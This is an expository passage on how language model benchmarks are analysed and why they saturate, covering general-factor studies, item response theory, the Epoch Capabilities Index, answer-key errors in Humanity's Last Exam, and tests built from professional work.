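The simplest method, principal component analysis, starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to have the same average and spread. A program then finds a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible between models. This sum is the first principal component. If the weights are all positive and similar, it is close to a plain average, and researchers often call it a general factor. The program repeats the process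 on the remaining variation to get a second component, then a third.

If every pair among k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in standardized scores. A large share therefore only shows that the benchmarks are strongly correlated, not why.

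*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 open models from 21 families (sets of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes). The benchmarks included MMLU and tests of common sense, school mathematics and programming. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three components accounted for about 97% of the variation.

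Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict how well models perform as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results. This is good evidence that scores on simple benchmarks can indicate capability on a different kind of task, but weaker evidence that examination scores alone can, because programming ability mattered most to the predictions.

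In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied 591 models with tests taken mostly from MMLU. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people. They acknowledged that their tests were fairly similar, which may have raised the figure. Models don't get tired or lose concentration, so their scores may also be more consistent than people's. Since most of the tests were examination subjects, the result is better evidence that an average score reflects knowledge across subjects than that it reflects ability at other tasks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what the tests measured "achievement" rather than intelligence.

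Some studies find more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three among 29 models on the HELM tasks, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension had correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so models that were strong in comprehension still tended to be strong in the others. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test collections that don't cover the full range of abilities.

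A single factor can also indicate a weakness in the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, adding an eleventh benchmark of the same type would tell us little about how models perform on tasks that none of them include.

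### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A plain average gives every question the same weight and can't fairly compare models that took different tests. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with both problems by estimating an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In its basic form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

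A model with an ability of 1 has a 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. Its chance is 50% on a question of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. For multiple choice, a longer version of the formula adds a minimum chance to account for guessing. With four options, the 73% becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

MMLU questions vary widely in difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* records the answers of 71 models to 13,868 of them. In this dataset, 99% of the models correctly answered a question about monopolistic competition, and 54% correctly answered one about the fallacy of extension. None gave the keyed answer to a law question about how many signatures a new political candidate must collect, though about 18 would have if all 71 had guessed at random. Either the question contains a wrong option that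 attracts nearly every model, or the answer key is wrong. The formula can't describe such a question, because it assumes that wrong answers come from low ability.

The formula is useful mainly because it lets researchers compare models that took different tests. If model A gets 73% on a test of difficulty 0, its ability is about 1. If model B gets 50% on a test of difficulty 2, its ability is 2, so B is more capable despite its lower score. To know how much harder the second test is, researchers need results from other models that have taken both.

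### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

The formula gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but enough models had taken several benchmarks to link them all. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, so a single number per model described the results well.

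Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, now combines 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI of visual puzzles on a grid:

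| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but models far above that level would all score close to 100% on ARC-AGI. WeirdML separates models over a wider range of ability.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the combined score was informative outside the benchmarks by comparing it with time horizons measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long people need for the task. The researchers fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond,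 the graduate-level science test, accounted for 75% by itself, and the median for single benchmarks was 62%.

Scores on a set of examination-style questions indicated how well models would perform on long practical tasks, though less accurately than a combination of benchmarks did. However, the models were released over several years in which nearly all scores rose. Any two measures that rise with release date will look related, even if neither would help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

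The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can inflate the index by optimising for the benchmarks.

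### Separating capability from size

The number of parameters affects almost every score a model gets, and nothing quite like it exists for people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that earlier studies had therefore mistaken size for a general ability. Kearns took all 4,395 open models with complete results in Hugging Face's public ranking and used their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks on which early models had done worse than the average human rater. The questions are multiple-choice but are not examination questions. One task is to recognise sarcasm, and another is to keep track of objects that people swap.

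The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then estimated how well a model of a given size should do on each task and subtracted that estimate from its score. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48, so models that did better than expected for their size on one task tended to do so on others.

Kearns's main model, which he calls the structured capabilities model, has three parts. It first corrects each score for guessing and stretches the scale near the top and bottom, using

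transformed score = ln((score − chance) / (1 − score))

apart from two constants for each task. This matters because a gain from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while a gain from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The model then estimates five capabilities, each of which may depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Finally, it treats each task score as a weighted sum of the capabilities plus an error that belongs to that task alone. If one task has confusing instructions, the error term can absorb their effect. Principal component analysis has no such term, so peculiarities of a single benchmark can end up in the estimate of a model's capability.

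These are the largest factors in three versions of the analysis, as shares of the variation that the factors explain:

| Scores | Includes model size? | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the last version, one large factor concerns counting and simple rules, another concerns sarcasm and common-sense judgments, and the third concerns keeping track of many steps. The third appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a single dominant factor in the first version.

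The middle row casts doubt on that conclusion. The dominant factor had split up before Kearns added size, so the transformation must have caused the split. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, too little for the factor to be merely a measure of size. The three smaller factors aren't necessarily independent abilities, because the analysis allows them to correlate and all three rise with size.

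Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks, he fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and tried it on the highest 20%:

| Method | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

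The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that difference came from one task, on working out when something could have happened. A language model's scores on other tasks predicted its missing score much better than its size did, which would be hard to explain if size were the only reason scores on different tasks were related.

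Kearns's sample of 4,395 models includes near-duplicates, so it provides less independent evidence than the same number of distinct models would. Ilić and Gignac, who used an earlier version of the same ranking, cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. All the tasks Kearns used are also multiple-choice, and skill at that format would make scores on them rise together.

### Why scores might rise together

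If scores were correlated only because larger models do better at everything, the correlations should mostly vanish among models of similar size. Kearns's drop from 0.64 to 0.48 suggests that size explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Parameter count is a crude measure, however, because two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Training compute, the total calculation used in training, reflects both size and amount of text. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, the logarithm of training compute accounted for over 90% of the variation in the first component, though the capability achieved with the same compute differed between families.

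Another way to account for general progress is to adjust for release date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU, and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. After the trend over time was removed from each benchmark, the share was still 77%. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

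Even if the correlation vanished among models of equal size, that would not rule out a single underlying ability. Older children read and calculate better than younger ones, partly because their memory and attention improve with age. Comparing only children of the same age would therefore also remove much of the effect of memory and attention. Similarly, extra training might improve one general ability in a model, which then improves everything else.

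Developers may also raise many scores by preparing models for the same tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the model to see any of the test questions. For example, a developer who knows that customers will look at MMLU might add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data.

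Newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same task-related data before testing them, which gave the older models similar preparation. After this, old and new models followed the same relationship between compute and accuracy. The newer models' apparent advantage had come from preparation for that type of test.

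This also complicates comparisons over time on other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. They attribute the fall to better training methods. If some of those methods prepare models for widely used tests, the improvement will be smaller on tasks that nobody prepared for.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for that work because customers want every ability. Scores would still rise together because the same companies have the money and staff to improve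 all the abilities.

The analysis found some evidence for the contingent world. The general component covered about half the variation. A second, smaller component was higher in models that were good at carrying out computer tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on programming. If programming and mathematics depended on one ability, that work should have improved both. The second component was only borderline significant, but later results are consistent with it. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better on software than their overall index predicted. The gap in mathematics had nearly closed in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics index was within a point of their overall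 index.

Scores can also correlate without either a single ability or deliberate preparation. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Language models learn from much the same web pages, so they could easily acquire many small, overlapping skills.

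A better test would use tasks that developers had not anticipated. If a model's general score predicted its results on these tasks as accurately as on familiar benchmarks, shared preparation would be a poor explanation for the correlation between scores. Epoch AI suggests such a test but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unfamiliar to a model without knowing its training data. More directly, researchers could train a model further on programming alone and measure whether its legal reasoning improved more than that of a copy given the same amount of other training. Correlations across finished models can't replace this experiment, because the models differ in too many ways.

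The evidence so far shows that size isn't the whole explanation and that preparation has distorted at least one major benchmark. It doesn't show how much of the remaining correlation comes from one ability and how much from similar training.

### Are models becoming more specialised?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. But the last figure is nearly worthless, since four models are far too few to estimate the correlations between four benchmarks. The leading models were also nearing full marks on some of the tests, so their scores were close together. Small errors then make up more of the differences between models, which lowers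 the correlations even if no model has specialised.

He also removed the general component from the five-benchmark results and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders, which he took as a sign of specialisation under the general factor. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weight, removing the component forces each model's remainders to add up to about zero. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

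The remainders for competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated, at 0.59, as were those for school mathematics and programming, at 0.53. MMLU's remainders had no such correlation with those of any other benchmark. MMLU was a good indicator of a model's general level, but a high score did not show whether the model was unusually good at hard science or programming for that level.

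### From many models to one

Examination scores can correlate well with programming scores across many models and still predict a single model's programming score imprecisely. If programming scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.73 with examination scores, the typical error in predicting a model's programming score from its examination score is 15 × √(1 − 0.73²), or about 10 points. Without the examination score, the typical error would be 15 points, so knowing it removes only about a third of the error. Someone choosing a model for programming would get a much more accurate estimate by testing it on a few hundred programming problems.

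A correlation across models also can't show what will happen when one model changes. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but a person who gains weight doesn't get taller. Likewise, a developer may raise a model's law score by training it on thousands of practice questions without changing its programming ability.

A general factor also cannot show that all the models lack a particular ability. Factor analysis uses differences between models, so a task that every model fails does not affect the result. A set of models could have a very strong general factor even if none of them could ask a patient about a missing symptom.

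## Can examination questions stay hard enough to separate models?

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be an "enduring and informative goalpost" for language models. The best model scored 48.9% when the test came out in September 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and that December Gemini Ultra just passed the estimated expert score of 89.8% by voting among several attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% without voting in late 2024. Models took between three and a little over four years to pass the expert estimate on MMLU. They passed the human baseline in about 20 months on SuperGLUE and in little more than a year on GLUE.

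MMLU lasted fairly long for a language-model benchmark, but it became less informative as scores rose. In the basic formula of item response theory, a question gives p(1 − p) information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so a test needs about five times as many questions to compare models that get 95% right as precisely as models that get half right. Errors in MMLU's answer key make comparison harder still, because even a perfect test-taker would lose a few points.

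Researchers responded with harder questions, which they selected in different ways:

| Benchmark | How its designers selected hard questions | Early score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Most skilled non-specialists got them wrong | 39% (GPT-4) | 95.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | Most of a group of small models got them wrong | 72.6% (GPT-4o) | Above 87% for the top 15 models |
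| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Leading models got them wrong | 13.4% (o3-mini) | 53.3% |

### GPQA and the limits of web search

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Other people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in the same field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent an average of over 30 minutes per question. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the specialists' score from 65% to 53% and the non-specialists' from 34% to 12%.

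Testing specialists and non-specialists helps to separate hard questions from bad ones. If a question's answer key is wrong, specialists will usually be marked wrong along with non-specialists. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong.

This selection makes the answer key more trustworthy but makes the comparison with people unfair. The specialists who checked the questions would score perfectly on Diamond because it leaves out every question they missed. A fair human score would have to come from specialists who took no part in choosing the questions.

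On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third is one and a half questions out of 198, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the test no longer separates them.

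Safety filters have also become a problem for science questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a filter that blocks some requests about biology and chemistry, and developers can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but 55.56% if each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 75 of the 198 questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points. Expert questions in biology and chemistry can resemble dangerous requests, so a score on them may depend more on a company's filter than on its model's ability to answer them.

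Some evaluators still use such questions. Artificial Analysis replaced three saturated tests in its main index but kept GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On one of the new tests, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 11.6%, and several models solved none of the problems. So it was still possible in early 2026 to write problems that nearly all models failed.

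### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, was one of the organisers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best models scored above 90% on MMLU and that researchers needed a harder test.

Humanity's Last Exam invited experts around the world to send in questions and offered prizes from a $500,000 fund. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Each question had to have a short answer that anyone could check against the key but that a quick web search would not find.

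Question writers had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, before submitting it. The system rejected questions that the models answered correctly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed these questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a further group of experts chose which questions to accept. The final benchmark has 2,500 questions, most of which require a short written answer.

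The first scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In 2026, Fable 5 scored 53.3%, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5's filter blocked, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. This was the highest score recorded at the time.

The first scores were low partly because of the filter. Suppose a model reliably answers 700 of 1,000 expert-written questions and always fails the other 300. If the organisers keep only those 300, the model will score zero. GPT-4o scored 2.7% instead of zero because models don't always give the same answer twice. Because of the filter, its score doesn't show how well it would do on expert questions in general.

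The filter also lowers some models' scores more than others'. A second model that could answer 700 of the same 1,000 questions, but whose successes were unrelated to the first model's, would get about 70% of the remaining 300 right, while the first model would get none. Real models answer many of the same questions correctly, so the effect is much smaller in practice. But o3-mini came out after the organisers had collected the questions, so the filter may account for some of its lead over GPT-4o.

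### Why wrong answers survived the filter

A model can fail a question because it is difficult or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter passes the question in both cases. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass, because models would rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. They would then make up 16% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. (Authors sometimes reworded a question and tried again, so the real proportions may differ.) An author who had made a mistake would have seen the same encouraging result as one who had written a very hard question.

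FutureHouse, a laboratory that develops AI for science, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research. The exam's own reviewers had to find mistakes, but the article reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

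Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper, estimating that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across all subjects and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They also found that the rate depends on how many people check each question, rising to about 25% with a single reviewer. Some of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how the two groups reviewed the answers. Experts can also disagree with a correct answer, and "misleading" is a broader category than "wrong". But even 15.4% is more than twice the estimated 6.49% of faulty questions in MMLU.

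Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had defects only in their worked solutions, which don't affect the score. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the checked version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If both figures cover the same set of questions, and nearly all of the improvement came from the faulty ones, about a quarter of the questions were faulty.

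The way the questions were checked and corrected is a reason to treat the size of that improvement cautiously. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, had leading models attempt each question eight times and treated disagreement with the answer key as a sign of a possible error. Models also proposed some of the corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but this procedure is more likely to find mistakes that lower models' scores than mistakes that raise them.

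These errors leave less room for improvement than the scores suggest. If all the answers that experts disputed are wrong, someone who knew everything would score about 85%, so Fable 5 was about 31 points below that maximum instead of 47 points below 100%. The errors matter less for comparing a model at 53% with one at 13%, since no plausible number of errors in the answer key could explain a 40-point gap.

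### Examinations that nobody sits

No human candidates sit Humanity's Last Exam, unlike the examinations that MMLU and AGIEval draw on. Its contributors each wrote questions in their own specialty, and no school or profession uses the results to decide anything.

A score of 53.3% therefore cannot be compared with a human score. As with MMLU, no individual could cover so many fields, but a panel of specialists might score much higher, depending on how many answers in the key are correct. GPQA does have scores from specialists, though they were paid to check the benchmark and had not prepared as examination candidates would.

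The argument that examination questions show what a model has learned from reading also applies less well to Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to have questions that a quick search could not answer. Some of them still depend on obscure facts, but others require the model to work out something it is unlikely to have read.

These tests have kept the format of examinations, a question with one short answer that is easy to mark. That format can still be useful for measuring progress on difficult academic problems, but Phan and colleagues wrote that even a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own.

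### Tests made from professional work

Some researchers now give models pieces of professional work instead of looking for harder questions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from agriculture to law. More than 250 experts contributed, usually by submitting finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. By June 2026, 1,167 of the tasks had passed quality control, and 150 were public.

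An agent receives a task description and works on a virtual computer, where it can run commands, write code and click on things in ordinary applications. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Applying a colour filter would be too simple, and "design a game with monsters" would be too vague to mark.

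A program usually scores the work by comparing the agent's files with the expert's. Many tasks have a basic condition that the agent must meet to earn any credit. For example, an agent that writes instructions that would make a cutting machine's tool collide with something scores zero, however accurate the rest of its work is. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks that could only be marked by asking a model whether the result looked right, but a minority of the accepted tasks use a model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about images or video.

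These are the shares of tasks on which some agents earned full marks:

| Agent and model | Easier tasks (67) | One or more tasks per field (55) | Hardest tasks (38) | Overall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% | $570 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% | $2,402 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 20.4% | $87 |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.6% | $296 |

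Full marks are a strict standard, since Codex completed only 38.1% of the easier tasks perfectly but averaged 64.7 points out of 100 on them. The low scores on the hardest tasks may partly reflect how Sun and colleagues sorted them, because they describe this group as tasks on which most agents fail completely. The filter lowered the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam in a similar way. A second professional might also fail some of the automatic checks, so a human pass rate would make the agents' results much easier to interpret.

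Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of Claude Code's failures with Claude Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. Models do well on specialist examinations, but the knowledge missing here seems to be practical. Agents often wrote a quick script when a professional would have opened the usual software, and a multiple-choice question about engineering would be unlikely to reveal this.

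Tests of this kind vary widely in difficulty. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But on tax work, according to the leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, GPT-6 Astra passes only 4.8% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8%.

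In the tax test, agents have to search a client's records and notice problems that the client may have overlooked. A pass requires 95% of the available marks. If a task had 20 equally weighted requirements, an agent could miss one and still pass, but not two. A pass rate of 10.8% therefore means that a tax adviser would usually have something to correct, though failed attempts may still contain useful work.

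Medical benchmarks have moved in the same direction. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a shift from licensing questions to simulated consultations, tasks in electronic health records, and conversations that models grade against criteria written by doctors. These tests come closer to measuring the skills that licensing exams leave out. However, *READY or Not* (2026) argues that most tests of professional work still focus more on whether and how well an agent completes a task than on whether a company could rely on it in daily operation.

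### What the extra realism costs

Running Fable 5 on all of Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,174, or roughly a dollar a question. Running it on the roughly 150 public tasks of Agents' Last Exam cost about the same in total, or around $15 a task, and took 213 hours of agent running time.

With so few tasks, the results are much less precise. The standard error is about 3.5 points for a score of 24% on 152 tasks, compared with 1 point for a score of 53% on 2,500 questions. The top three agents in the table are within 4 points of one another, so the test doesn't show which is best, even though all three fail most of the tasks. To separate leading models, a benchmark needs enough items as well as difficult ones.

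Marking professional work is also harder. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key immediately, while each kind of task in Agents' Last Exam needs its own scoring program, which engineers write and experts check. GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, relies on experts to compare a model's work with a professional's. This lets it include work that no program can mark, such as a persuasive report, but someone has to pay the experts again for every new model.

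Examination questions are still good at covering many subjects cheaply. Sun and colleagues, with help from a language model, matched earlier benchmarks to their 55 fields and found that MMLU touched on 26, Humanity's Last Exam on 20 and GDPval on 16. However, a few questions about a field are a much weaker test than a project from it.

### Where examination banks are still useful

MMLU no longer separates the leading models, but many models score well below them. Llama 3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 66.6% on MMLU and 35.4% on MMLU-Pro. Questions are most informative when a model gets about half of them right, so MMLU and MMLU-Pro suit small models better than Humanity's Last Exam or a week-long engineering task. Even these questions can be too hard for some models, as MMLU was for the smaller GPT-3 models.

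Developers can also use examination questions while deciding how to train a model. To choose between two collections of text, they might pretrain a small model on each and compare the results. At that stage the models can't operate software or reliably follow instructions, but researchers can still compare the probabilities the models assign to the answer letters, which doesn't require the models to write anything.

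Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar with RoBERTa, whose score in Professional Law rose by 3.3 points after more pretraining on legal cases. With 1,534 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points if the two results are uncorrelated, so the improvement is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the two versions question by question might settle whether the improvement is real. The developer would still have to assume that text that helps a small model also helps a large one.

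Examination questions are also useful for testing models in less-studied languages. A test of professional work in Kyrgyz would need Kyrgyz-speaking specialists, local software and suitable projects, but the education ministry already has examination papers. Models still have room to improve on such questions. In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash led Qwen 3-32B by 32 points on questions about local knowledge, a far wider gap than any between the leading models on GPQA Diamond.
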